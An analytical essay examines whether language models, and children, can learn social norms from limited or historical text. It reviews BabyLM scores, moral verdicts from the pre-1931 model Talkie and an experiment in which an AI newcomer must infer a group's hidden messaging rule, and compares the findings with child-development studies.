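Small models trained on little text do much worse. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), a model with 360 million parameters trained on 10 million words of the 2026 BabyLM text scored 69.6 per cent on BLiMP but 50.4 per cent on EWoK. Guessing would give 50 per cent on either test. The EWoK figure is an average over all the domains, so the model could have done better on the social items than on the rest. But if it scored exactly 50 per cent on the other ten domains and every domain counted equally, its social score would be only about 55 per cent. Even that might mean little. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK as a supplementary test because its scores appear noisy.

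This is one model on the smaller track, and a model trained on 100 million words might do better. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the official 2026 tests, which cover grammar, the properties of objects, physical common sense, reading comprehension and resemblance to human reading times, among other things. None of them tests whether a model knows what is appropriate or forbidden, so neither track provides direct evidence about norms. There seems to be no established test of norm knowledge for models of this size.

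Such a test would be fairly easy to build. It could use BLiMP's format, with pairs like "People glared at him because he was shouting in the library" and "People glared at him because he was whispering in the library". A model would pass if it gave the first sentence the higher probability, after a correction for how common the two differing words are.

If a child-scale model failed the test, the failure alone would not support nativism. A model that can't tell helping from hindering lacks much more than a specialized mechanism for learning norms, so it would fail whether or not learning norms requires one. The failure would be informative only if the model did well on EWoK's social items, and on common sense generally, but still could not predict which acts draw disapproval. Success would show that a child-sized amount of text can be enough for a generic learner to pick up at least some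 norm content.

### What a small model may be missing

A model's score also depends on its design. One test in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* requires a model to keep track of objects as they are moved around in a text. Two models with 705 million parameters each were trained on the same 10 million words. The one built like GPT-2 scored 17.4 per cent, and the one built like GPT-J, a later design, scored 24.3. When the GPT-2 model was trained on 37 million words instead, it scored 16.4. All of these scores are poor, and some of the differences may be noise. But changing the design made more difference here than nearly quadrupling the text, so we can't infer from one network's failure how much text a better learner would need.

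Only some of the training text resembles what children hear. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that 39 per cent of the first BabyLM corpora was developmentally plausible, and that the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. This may not matter much for grammar, since the paper also cites work in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently help models learn the grammar of English, French or German. It could matter more for norms, because an encyclopedia has plenty of well-formed sentences but seldom includes anyone being told to stop misbehaving.

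A more serious objection is that children learn by taking part. A toddler who grabs a toy hears "Give it back!" within a second or two, when she knows what "it" is, who is cross and what she has just done. A transcript of the same scene may include the words but not the grab, the toy or the tone of voice. Parents also adjust what they say to what the child is doing and can understand, so the small amount of language she hears is unusually well suited to her.

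Researchers have begun to train small models through interaction with larger ones, as in the BabyLM "interaction" track described in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). The results so far are mixed. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, an article by a participant, reports that borrowing from patterns of human language acquisition can improve learning. But *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) concludes in its title that neither dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough to make a model communicative.

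This doesn't refute the objection, because a larger model's corrections are still text and concern only what the small model has written. The small model doesn't receive physical affection for sharing, as a child might. For now, the failures of child-scale models fit equally well with the view that children need inherited mechanisms for handling norms and the view that they need people who respond to them.

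### How often children hear about norms

The total of 100 million words doesn't measure how many of them concern norms. Researchers could estimate this from recordings of families by counting how often adults tell children what they may or must do, and how often they give a reason. They could use the CHILDES database, which holds transcripts of conversations between adults and children in more than 40 languages.

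Heyes cites evidence about whether and how norms come up, rather than how often. In one study, Western parents talked with their children about why characters in a picture book should be helped and not harmed. The parents referred to fairness more often when the character belonged to the child's own group than to another group. A child in such a conversation hears a reason for a norm and may also pick up an idea of whom it protects, which her parents may not have meant to teach. Heyes adds that there is ample anecdotal and ethnographic evidence that people teach infants to share and help, and that children learn to do so in social play.

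A rough calculation suggests why the number of words a child hears matters. Suppose, for illustration, that one sentence in 500 tells a child that something is or isn't allowed, and that the sentences she hears average five words. If she has heard 42 million words by her fifth birthday, she has heard about 8.4 million sentences, including nearly 17,000 statements of norms. That is about nine a day, which many parents of toddlers would think is low.

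Whether seventeen thousand examples amount to a rich stimulus depends on how they are distributed across rules. If half of them are about hitting, food and bedtime, a child gets many examples of a few rules and hardly any of the rest. She might hear only once, or never, that one doesn't read over a stranger's shoulder. A nativist should look for poverty of the stimulus in rules like this, and an empiricist would have to explain how children learn them by generalising from the rules they do hear.

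### Models trained on old text

Researchers can also keep the amount of text fixed and change its content. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that the simplest approach, prompting a modern model to answer like someone from the past, did not produce convincing period prose. Further training on old texts helped, but human readers could still distinguish the results from real period prose. According to the paper, only pretraining a model on old text is guaranteed to avoid anachronism.

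Several groups have now run such experiments. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares models whose text ends at dates between 1875 and 1930. *Introducing talkie* (2026), by Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, describes one of the largest such models, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford also built a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of training computation, but trained it on text from today's web. The pair is useful because the two models differ in the text they were trained on, though Talkie's corpus is still far from child-scale, at about 2,000 times a child's 100 million words.

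Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared moral verdicts from Talkie and GPT-5.5 on twelve subjects, including contraception, capital punishment, interracial marriage and women in high political office. They turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences, which the models completed with a verdict and then a reason. One sentence, based on a question from 1936, was about a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough for both of them. The researchers sampled each item 25 times and noted which side each model usually took.

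The two models gave opposite answers on ten of the twelve items. Talkie described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful" on the grounds that racial differences are hostile to harmony in marriage. It called spanking a child who misbehaves "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", but it gave answers both for and against spanking and euthanasia.

The two models disagreed on ten of the twelve items, but the items were contested, so this is weak evidence of how much the models would disagree over moral questions in general. The models differ in size and training as well as in the age of their text. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a comparison with Talkie's modern twin.

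They also compared Talkie's verdicts with Gallup polls, which recorded what most Americans once thought about eight of the items. Talkie matched the majority view on five of them. Random guessing would match at least five out of eight about 36 per cent of the time. If we leave out abortion, where the poll asked about one particular case, Talkie matched five out of seven, and guessing would do at least as well about 23 per cent of the time. The polls are also later than Talkie's text, and opinion may have changed in between. So there is fairly good evidence that Talkie's verdicts differ from a modern model's, but very little that they match those of Americans in 1930.

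Other historical models provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish texts from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. This is a single sample, and the prompt named the topic. Given the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice.

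Some social scientists hope to use these models to study past societies. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* presents them as encoding the normative patterns of those societies, but *Chronologic* (2026) warns that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them. Yakura and colleagues point out that the surviving record over-represents people who could write and get published. A housemaid in 1900, for example, knew a lot about manners, but very little of that knowledge reached print. This bias is a serious problem for historians, but it matters less for an argument about learnability, which depends only on whether the model learned the norms in its text.

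Heyes agrees with Sripada and Stich that the content of norms is learned, so a finding that models' norms follow their text would fit both accounts. It would count only against a form of content nativism that nobody defends, in which verdicts on matters such as working wives are inherited. Mikhail and Hauser propose more abstract principles, which Yakura's items do not test.

Talkie could test them, though. Its training text ends decades before philosophers began to discuss runaway trolleys, so it should not contain the published verdicts that make modern models' answers hard to interpret. If Talkie judged the flood more harshly when saving the village depended on ruining Petra's barn, it could not have copied that from the trolley literature. It might still have learned the principle from theology, where writers had distinguished means from side effects for centuries. The training text also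 includes some later documents. Levine and colleagues found that Talkie knows some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations because their filter missed these documents.

### Changing one ingredient

Old and modern corpora differ in almost every way, including spelling, subject matter and who was allowed to publish. Researchers therefore need to vary one kind of text at a time to find out which kinds models learn norms from.

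*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compares models trained on different modern corpora. The models continued prompts about people of different genders and ethnic groups, and the researchers measured how positive the continuations were against a baseline from Wikipedia. Models trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, tended to be more positive about all the ethnic groups, while models trained on the researchers' own corpus, HC4, were generally more neutral. So the choice of corpus affects how a model writes about people. But the study measured tone towards groups, not judgments about conduct, and the corpora differ in many ways, which makes it hard to tell which difference affected the tone.

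An experiment on norms could train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with the etiquette guides, advice columns and sermons replaced by an equal amount of unrelated text, such as chemistry. Both models would still read the novels, letters and news. They would then predict people's ratings of the 555 everyday scenarios from the survey tests. If the model trained without the advice did nearly as well, it must have learned most of the norms from descriptions of what people do and how others react, which is closer to what Sripada and Stich's acquisition mechanism is supposed to do. If it did much worse, explicit commentary would matter a great deal to this kind of learner. That result would fit Heyes's account, which gives commentary a central role in building explicit norm psychology, though children might still learn norms with less of it.

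Removing all the advice would be difficult because it also appears in fiction, where characters often lecture each other about manners. A filter that caught every "ought" would remove large parts of some novels, such as Jane Austen's. A more realistic experiment would remove different proportions of the advice and measure how quickly the predictions got worse.

### Base models and assistants

Most claims about what text alone can teach are based on assistants such as GPT-4.5, whose knowledge of norms may come partly from post-training. Post-training can bring a model's answers closer to people's, as it seems to have done for GPT-3 on stories about beliefs, or move them further away, as it did for Llama on Cheung's dilemmas.

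*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares five pairs of models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families before and after post-training. It scores how favourably each model writes about religious groups, relative to Christianity. All five base models were least favourable to atheism and more favourable to Buddhism than to Christianity, and both patterns remained after post-training. But in all five pairs, post-training raised the score for Islam and lowered the score for atheism, which fell from −0.77 to −1.02 in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Here pretraining seems to have produced the overall pattern, while post-training adjusted it. These scores measure attitudes to groups, so we can't assume that judgements of conduct follow the same pattern.

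More training on moral questions does not necessarily improve a model's judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained models to argue about moral dilemmas, using rewards the models generated themselves. The paper distinguishes consistency, which is whether a verdict stays the same when the order of the options is reversed, from validity, which includes whether it stays the same when a user slips premises into the question. Its title describes the trained models as "decisive but pliable". A person whose opinions are always firm but depend on who is asking does not have much norm competence.

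Assistants also sometimes give no verdict. In 94 of 300 initial answers to Yakura's items, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a position, so the researchers restricted it to two verdicts. Some of its ten disagreements with Talkie may therefore come from answers it would not have given without this restriction.

Base models are hard to test for a different reason, which is that the researcher has to write an opening that only a verdict could complete. Yakura's group first tried "For a woman to end a pregnancy is", which Talkie continued as if it were about childbirth, so they changed the wording to "deliberately end a pregnancy". When they added an instruction to avoid circular reasoning, the model repeated words from the instruction and its reasoning was still circular. A poor result from a base model may therefore reflect a badly chosen opening more than a failure to learn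 the norm.

It isn't clear which version of Talkie produced the verdicts in that study. One appendix describes the historical model as having no instruction tuning, while another refers to the instruction-tuned version that participants talked to. The difference matters because Talkie's post-training included modern feedback. Levine and colleagues began it with questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, but then used one version of Claude to judge Talkie's answers and another as its partner in practice conversations. They acknowledge that this makes Talkie more modern, and an earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after the process. Verdicts from the base model would be better evidence of what it learned from the old text, while verdicts from the chat version would show that its old-fashioned views persisted despite some modern feedback.

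*A Language Model from 1913* measured how well the base and chat versions of Talkie predict real text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. On text from before Talkie's cutoff, the base version scored 1.138 and the chat version scored 1.320. The post-training that improved Talkie's conversation also made it worse at predicting the kind of writing it learned from.

Even a new base model may not have learned only from human text. Today's web includes a lot of writing by AI assistants, and Levine and colleagues note that current models are related through synthetic data and training on each other's outputs. A base model trained on thousands of chatbot answers about right and wrong has indirectly received some human feedback. Talkie's base model avoids most of this problem, apart from whatever the filter missed.

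Children learn from adults' corrections as well as from talk, so research on how they learn norms should look at post-trained models as well as base models. A base model can show how much a learner gets from reading, and the difference between it and its post-trained version can show how much correction adds. Researchers could measure that difference for norms in an existing model by turning the 555 scenarios into unfinished sentences, as Yakura's group did with the polls, and giving them to both versions.

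## Tests of whether models can learn an unfamiliar group's norms

A model may be able to report that Americans disapprove of shouting in church because that fact appeared thousands of times in its training text. To test whether it can also learn a norm that wasn't in that text, researchers have to invent one. Suppose the members of a group always write "brimble" where other people write "because", and ignore anyone who doesn't. Since the rule is invented, a newcomer who starts writing "brimble" must have learned it from the group, which shows norm acquisition and not just memory for norm content.

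Real groups have plenty of such rules, even though they look contrived. Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and social norms at Johns Hopkins University, calls them "silly rules". Groups enforce dress codes and greeting rituals, for example, though these make little difference to anyone's welfare. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, she and two colleagues define normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions, trace them to particular behaviours and adjust. (The MINT Lab, a research group, uses the same phrase for the quality of a model's moral reasoning.) Hadfield's definition closely matches what Sripada and Stich's acquisition mechanism is supposed to do. A generic learner that met it would therefore be a bigger problem for mechanism nativists than any survey score could be.

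### A debate with a hidden rule

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), including Hadfield, turned Hadfield's idea into an experiment. Three language models discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. Two of them, both copies of OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano, follow a norm. The third, a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, is a newcomer that does not know the norm. If the newcomer's latest message follows the norm, it gets to read the others' reasoning, which helps it answer the question. If the message breaks the norm, the others reply only "No response." The researchers chose this sanction because people often punish with silence or exclusion, without saying which rule someone has broken.

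Each run covers 50 questions, with three rounds of discussion per question. The newcomer starts by watching the other two talk, then takes part more and more often. Its instructions, which don't mention norms, encourage it to debate and, if the others avoid it, to find constructive ways to restart the conversation.

Wynn and colleagues wrote 48 norms. They adapted 38 from a test of how well models follow instructions, such as including a check mark, using the word "true" exactly twice or writing fewer than 30 words. The other ten use made-up words, for example beginning every message with "gramblix". These ten give the clearest evidence of learning, because a chatbot is very unlikely to write "gramblix" by chance, whereas it may well write three paragraphs or open with "Great question!" without having learned anything from the group.

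### The newcomer with only a memory

In the first version of the experiment, the newcomer's only help was a record of its last ten debates, included in its prompt. It seldom followed the norm and answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly. It still followed the norm very rarely when it ran on Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model made by Anthropic, so Gemma 3's small size cannot be the whole explanation.

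The instructions may explain more of it, because nothing in the prompt suggested that the group had a rule. A model that wants to restart a conversation might reasonably respond to silence by being friendlier or explaining its answer more clearly, as most of us would with a colleague who had stopped replying. A person would probably notice that both strangers began every message with "gramblix", but Wynn and colleagues did not put people in the newcomer's position, so we don't know how soon a person would think of doing the same.

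The newcomer also learns little from the sanction. Suppose it had a list of all 48 norms, considered them equally likely, and sent a message that happened to satisfy five. A refusal would rule out only those five, whereas admission would rule out the other 43. But the newcomer has no list, and until it knows the norm it gets almost nothing but refusals. It can learn far more by reading what the others write to each other, so success in the experiment depends mostly on close observation.

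### Adding a module

Wynn's group then gave the newcomer what they call a normative module. The newcomer drafts a message, and the module edits the draft to fit the group before sending it. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit shows a language model some of the group's past conversations and asks it to make the draft consistent with them.
- Infer + Edit first asks the model to state the group's rule in a sentence or two, then to apply it.
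- The Contrastive module compares the group's own messages with messages that got the newcomer refused.
- The Theory of Mind module records what the newcomer believes about the norm and what each of the other agents seems to believe.

All four modules helped. Direct Edit, the simplest, did best, and with it the newcomer followed the norm 61 per cent of the time on average. The choice of model inside the module mattered at least as much. Averaged over the modules, the newcomer followed the norm 69 per cent of the time with Gemma 4 31B, but only 36 per cent with Qwen3 8B and 35 per cent with GPT-5 Nano. Infer + Edit depended most on the model. Its rate was 63 per cent with Gemma but only 12 per cent with GPT-5 Nano and 6 per cent with Qwen, presumably because a wrong guess about the rule spoils every later edit.

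The kind of norm made a large difference too:

| Kind of norm | Average rate | Example | Rate for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61% | Include a check mark | 79% |
| Insert a made-up word | about 45% | Use "frim" at least three times | 63% |
| Replace a word with a made-up one | 30% | Write "drendal" for "and" | 15% |
| Use a word an exact number of times | 17% | Use "true" exactly twice | 6% |

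These models are good at spotting a conspicuous token and adding it, but they have much more trouble with rules they must follow throughout a message. Part of the trouble is execution, since a person can know that she must never write "and" and still slip. A low score on such a norm therefore does not show that the model failed to identify the norm.

Some of the failures also come from the prompts. The Contrastive module ends with an instruction to use plain text "with no special characters", but 16 of the 48 norms require a symbol or an emoji. With Qwen, this module scored 79 per cent on a star symbol and zero on a star emoji. Wynn and colleagues suggest that such reversals reflect how models split text into tokens or which templates they have learned, but the ban on special characters seems at least as likely a cause. The Theory of Mind module's prompt includes a statement that the norm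 has nothing to do with length, which makes "write fewer than 30 words" very hard to discover. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption doesn't suit length norms.

The norm-by-norm figures are best read as a rough guide. The paper's full list of results has 71 entries instead of 48, and 19 of the 23 extra ones have rates of 3 per cent or less. The norm of including the phrase "As an AI language model" seems to be listed twice, at 31 per cent and at zero. The extra entries may come from incomplete or differently configured runs. The check mark has a rate of 79 per cent in the paper's discussion but 55 per cent in this list. The ten norms that use made-up words average about 34 per cent here, ranging from 12 per cent for "drendal" to 55 per cent for "frim". Even the lower figures are well above what chance would produce for made-up words.

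### Copying habits along with the norm

A newcomer to a group has to distinguish its norms from its members' personal habits. In an office, for example, she may have to work out that everyone is expected to sign off with "Best", while writing in lower case is just one colleague's habit. Wynn and colleagues tested whether models can make this distinction by giving individual background agents habits of their own, drawn from the same list as the norms. The group did not enforce these habits, so a newcomer could ignore them and still be admitted.

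The newcomers copied these habits anyway. Combinations of module and model that followed the norm better also picked up more habits. When the norm was to include a lightning-bolt emoji, a Theory of Mind module listed the lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" as required in every response, and gave a nonexistent purpose for each. In another run, where the norm was to include a star, the Contrastive module misidentified the norm as writing "velmish". The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which have access to the newcomer's refused messages, copied somewhat less than the others.

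Many newcomers copied habits more often than they followed the norm, but that comparison is less striking than it sounds. The researchers counted a message as over-imitation if it contained any of the habits. Suppose a newcomer copies every feature it sees, norm or habit, with the same probability of 0.4, and that there are three habits. It follows the norm in 40 per cent of its messages, but the share that contain at least one habit is

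1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

So a newcomer with no preference for the habits would still seem to favour them almost two to one.

The copying is also hard to call irrational, because a newcomer that imitates everything gets admitted every time. To find out which feature mattered, it would have to leave one out and risk a refusal. It could test all four features in four rounds, and each run had about 150, but none of the modules planned such a test. Wynn and colleagues seem right to think that future systems will need to determine whether the group would still have refused a message without a particular feature.

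Still, a model could have separated the norm from the habits without experimenting, by comparing how often each appeared. Both background agents followed the norm in every message, whereas each habit belonged to only one of them, so in 60 messages the norm would appear 60 times and a habit about 30. People use frequency in this way when they treat what is common as what is right. But with only two background agents, half the community has each habit. In a group of ten, the same habit would appear in a tenth of the messages, so its frequency would be a weaker explanation for a model copying it.

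### When copying is costly

If a newcomer copies habits because copying has no drawback, adding a drawback should change its behaviour. The researchers limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the background agents habits that use up words, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or writing an alliterative sentence for each letter from A to Z. The newcomer and its module were both given the limit. A sonnet takes roughly 110 words, so a newcomer that opened with one would have less than half its message left for the answer and the norm.

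Newcomers did much worse under almost every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the earlier tests, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. The drop was largest for the combinations that had copied most when copying carried no penalty. Wynn and colleagues conclude that models keep copying even when it makes them do worse, and that what looked like norm learning was "merely indiscriminate imitation".

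That pattern supports their explanation, but norm-following may also have dropped partly because the long habits made the norm harder to notice. A check mark is easy to spot in a short answer and much harder to spot among 26 sentences of alliteration. Testing the same habits without the word limit would help to separate the two explanations. If the newcomers then followed the norm, the number of words that copying uses up would explain the drop, and if they still didn't, the difficulty of spotting the norm would explain it.

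The researchers also say that the deficit is not merely a matter of prompting or scale. For norm-following alone, this is hard to reconcile with their own results, because a prompt as simple as Direct Edit's made a large difference and a larger model nearly doubled the rate. But the results give no sign that scale alone would make models more selective, since the stronger combinations copied more habits. The three models for which the paper reports averages are, however, small or middling by the standards of late 2026.

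### Whether children are more selective

Wynn's group compares the models with children, who also copy unnecessary actions. In the usual experiment, as Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe it, an adult performs an irrelevant action and then one that produces a reward. Most children copy both. If a puppet then skips the irrelevant action, children often tell it that it has made a mistake, so they seem to see the whole sequence as the proper way to do the task. Evans (2018) notes that no other species has been observed to over-imitate.

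The most important evidence of selectivity for Wynn's argument is a 2016 experiment by Keupp and others, in which preschoolers copied irrelevant actions less when copying them meant a material loss. The models appeared not to be selective in this way, but their task differed from the children's. A child in front of a box can often see that an action doesn't help get the reward. The newcomer in the debate can't see which symbol opens the conversation, because a lightning bolt and a star are equally arbitrary. It could learn which one to use only from the group's reactions.

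Children do not always drop an action when it loses them a reward. In an experiment reported by Zhao (2023), building a tower got in the way of collecting marshmallows. Children who understood the tower as the goal copied the actions needed to build it, even though they ended up with considerably fewer marshmallows. Whether a child drops an action that loses her a reward seems to depend on what she thinks the activity is for.

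Younger children can be quick to infer norms where none exist. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) showed three-year-olds an adult who took pieces of rubbish out of a bin bag, laughed in surprise and did something pointless with them, such as pushing a broken snail shell along with a piece of wood. The adult demonstrated the action to some children. Others only saw a stranger do it at the next table, either deliberately or by accident ("Oops!"). A puppet that had been asleep then achieved the same result in a different way.

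Each of the 48 children saw four such scenes. On average they protested 0.94 times after a demonstration, 0.81 times after a stranger's deliberate act, and 0.19 times after an accident. The adult had stated no rule, and nobody had approved or disapproved of anything. Schmidt and colleagues describe the children as "promiscuous" in attributing norms. Even after a demonstration or deliberate act, the protest rate was low, at about one scene in five, but they say this is typical for such studies and some children may have been too shy to object.

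So three-year-olds also mistake one person's whim for a rule, and on much less evidence than Wynn's newcomers had. But they did not treat accidental actions as rules. This is a problem for Heyes if children protest simply because they expected something else, since they saw the same movement in the accidental scenes as in the deliberate ones and it should have become equally familiar. Heyes could answer that the children may have paid less attention to the accidents because the stranger did not look at what she was doing, or that three-year-olds have heard "Oops!" often enough to know that the action that comes with it isn't worth repeating.

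Young children don't always treat reactions as the decisive evidence either. In *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, children gave more weight to what a group did than to how the group responded to it. Young children may therefore not consistently meet Hadfield's definition of normative competence, which starts with detecting sanctions.

Older children have abilities that the debate does not test. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025) examines whether children in an unfamiliar but realistic setting can infer how generous people there are, extend the inference to behaviour they haven't seen, and change what they do. A norm about "gramblix" doesn't support such inferences, even about whether the group also expects "zorbax". One module with Qwen opened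 with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time when "zorbax" was the norm.

### What the need for a module suggests

Wynn and colleagues argue that normative competence needs a "structural prior", meaning a built-in assumption about what following a norm involves. A mechanism nativist could cite this as support, because the newcomer had general learning and a memory of ten debates but improved only when engineers added a separate component for norms. That component looks rather like Sripada and Stich's acquisition mechanism.

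The resemblance is limited, because a module is an ordinary language model with instructions in English. The Contrastive prompt, for instance, defines a norm as a behaviour whose absence leads to exclusion, states that the group has one, and lists the forms it might take. The network itself doesn't change. This is more like an aunt telling her nephew before a visit that the family won't speak to him unless he greets everyone properly. According to Heyes, people first come to think explicitly about norms through this kind of talk.

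Direct Edit fits the nativist reading even less well, because its prompt doesn't mention norms. The prompt only calls for a message consistent with "the communication patterns" in the transcripts, yet Direct Edit beat three designs in which the model guessed at rules. A starter kit might include a general wish to resemble the people around you, but that wish isn't specific to norms. Imitation also explains why Direct Edit would pick up habits so readily, since the method can't distinguish what the group merely does from what the group demands.

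The Theory of Mind module's results do not settle whether mentalizing helps, as Heyes's account implies it should. In a follow-up with Qwen on six norms, the module reached 20 per cent and Infer + Edit reached 2 per cent. But the module calls the language model five times after each debate and Infer + Edit only once, so the extra computation may explain the difference. Asking the module to consider what the others thought about the newcomer added 1.1 percentage points, which is too small a gain to be informative given standard errors of about 15 points.

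None of this shows where people get their equivalent of the module. Engineers wrote the instructions for the model, but a child could get the equivalent from genes or from other people. A better experiment would leave the instructions out and train one model in thousands of small communities, each with a different invented norm, rewarding it only when the group accepted it. If the model then entered a new community and began looking for the norm unprompted, general learning would have produced something that works like an acquisition mechanism.

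In *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (Köster and Hepach, 2024), 11-month-olds watched a group respond to one of its members. Their pupils widened, a sign of surprise, when the group rejected someone who had behaved like everyone else or welcomed someone who had behaved differently. Babies of this age can't have learned the link between conformity and approval by discussing it, but they have watched people for nearly a year and could have picked it up through the sort of simple learning that Heyes allows in early childhood. The result makes it harder to claim that children need explanations before they can connect sanctions with conduct, though it doesn't show that the connection is innate.

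### Conventions among models

Groups of models can also settle on shared practices of their own. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had populations of language models play a naming game. In each round, two agents each choose a name from a list, and their payoffs depend on whether the names match. Each agent sees a history of earlier rounds, including the choices and its payoffs. Over repeated rounds, populations of Llama 3 models settled on one name without anyone telling them which to use.

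Some of the populations' choices reflected preferences the agents started with. When the list was the whole alphabet, individual agents favoured "A" before they had any history, and the populations settled on "A". Given only Q and M, the populations chose M in all 40 runs, and given "Alice" and "Bob", they chose "Alice" in all 40. This resembles how Griffiths and Kalish's chains of learners converge to their prior. With F and J, the populations chose F in 24 of 40 runs. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 27 per cent of the time, so here the agents may have had no meaningful preference and the early rounds could have decided the outcome.

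Agreeing on a shared name is a real achievement for generic learners, and children do something similar. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (2026) recounts that five-year-olds spontaneously create norms in new cooperative games. But a shared name is not yet an enforced norm, because an agent that picks the wrong name loses points through the mismatch itself, without anyone having to disapprove. The agent can do well by repeating whatever has worked lately. It also doesn't have to work out what caused the payoff, since only the name varies and the payoff arrives at once.

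An experimenter could distinguish a convention from a norm by paying one agent a bonus for saying "B" in a population that says "A". If saying "A" is only a convention, the agent will switch once the bonus exceeds what it loses from mismatches, and the others will have no reason to object except that their own scores suffer. If it is a norm, the others may penalise the agent even when doing so lowers their own scores. *The emergence of human prosociality* argues that children may follow a norm either because they are committed to it or merely to avoid trouble, whereas correcting a stranger when they have nothing at stake suggests that they care how their group does things. The three-year-olds who objected to the puppet had nothing to gain if it handled the snail shell properly.

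The agents in the naming game had no opportunity to correct others in this way. Neither did Wynn's newcomer, because the background agents did all the enforcing. The debate could easily be extended by adding a second newcomer once the first has learned to write "gramblix". The first could then decide whether to share its reasoning with the second. If it replied "No response.", it might be enforcing the norm or just copying another of the group's habits. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking whether it refused only messages without "gramblix".

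## Tests in physical scenes and the role of a body

In the debate with the hidden rule, the newcomer could read everything that mattered, including the group's refusals. Children seldom get all of this in words. The boy at the dinner table has to notice his aunt's glare, see that she is looking at the guest and not at the clock, and connect the look with the guest's first mouthful. The view that a system without eyes or a body can't know norms conflates three separate claims.

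The concept claim is that ideas such as "rude" or "too close" depend on sensory experience. The perception claim is that applying a norm requires perceiving the scene, since nobody can follow a rule about staring without knowing who is looking at whom. The stakes claim is that only a creature with a body that others can hurt or shut out will care about norms, so it concerns motive rather than knowledge. Either of the first two claims could be true without the other, and the evidence on them points in different directions.

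### What a language already contains

Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, give reasons to doubt the concept claim. They argue that a vocabulary stores distinctions that earlier speakers worked out. Hardly anyone could invent number words, but children learn them readily, and people without them struggle with exact quantities even in a numerate society. A language is therefore a compressed record of what many generations found worth distinguishing. A network predicting the next word in this record does better if it models what produced the record, namely people describing their world. A strong enough learner should then recover much of the world's structure as humans see it, including causal links that researchers had thought impossible to learn from passive observation.

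Lupyan et al.'s examples don't include norms, but their argument applies to norms too. To eavesdrop is to listen secretly to talk that isn't meant for you, and the word implies disapproval. A child who learns both "overhear" and "eavesdrop" picks up the distinction from the words instead of having to discover it. A model that predicts how stories about eavesdropping continue has to keep track of who was entitled to hear what, and it can do that without being able to hear. Lupyan et al. acknowledge that how much text it needs is a separate question.

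Defenders of embodied cognition reply that words get their meaning from seeing, touching and moving, so a learner with only text has a limited grasp of the concepts. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* by comparing GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's ratings of 4,442 words with people's ratings. Some scales measured emotion, salience or how easily one can picture what the word refers to. Others measured how much people experience it through each sense or through movements of parts of the body.

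On the first group of scales, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. On the sensory and motor scales, it was 0.35 and 0.57. Both models' correlations exceeded 0.90 for whether a word stands for something good or bad, but were only 0.38 and 0.58 for experience through the feet and legs.

So language alone does seem to leave something out, but most of what is missing isn't part of norm concepts. "Rude", for example, has more to do with people and feelings than with bodily movement. The models may still lack a sense of degree, such as how long a look has to last before it becomes a stare.

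Xu and colleagues link GPT-4's better scores to its training on images, because it improved most on the scales most closely related to vision. OpenAI had disclosed little about how the two models differed, so other changes could explain part of the improvement. If the images did help, they did so even though GPT-4 had no body.

### Learning without a sense

People blind from birth are a natural test of the concept claim, particularly for colour, because touch reveals almost nothing about it. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born blind understood and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people did. What other people tell us can apparently replace a good deal of experience.

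Xu and colleagues also point out that such studies test few words, and that a concept like red involves objects and emotions as well as a visual sensation, so a blind person may match a sighted one on some of these and not on others. Blind people can learn properties such as shape by touch. They also have families, bodies and four other senses, so doing well without sight is very different from doing well with text alone.

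A man blind from birth, in a community that considers red clothes disrespectful at a funeral, can know that norm and explain it. He can also be annoyed when his sister tells him that a cousin has come in red. But he can't see the colour himself, so he needs somebody to describe it before he can apply the norm. A text-only model depends on descriptions in the same way for everything, not just colour.

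Lupyan et al. report that sighted deaf children who have not been exposed to a conventional sign language struggle with tasks about other people's minds. They cite Gagne and Coppola, who concluded from work with deaf adults that seeing social interactions does not make up for missing language in understanding false beliefs. People with little access to language often miss out on much else, including schooling, so language may not be the whole explanation. But the finding fits Heyes's view that children develop mentalizing largely through conversation, and it counts against the view that sight is the real source of social knowledge and language is only a poor substitute.

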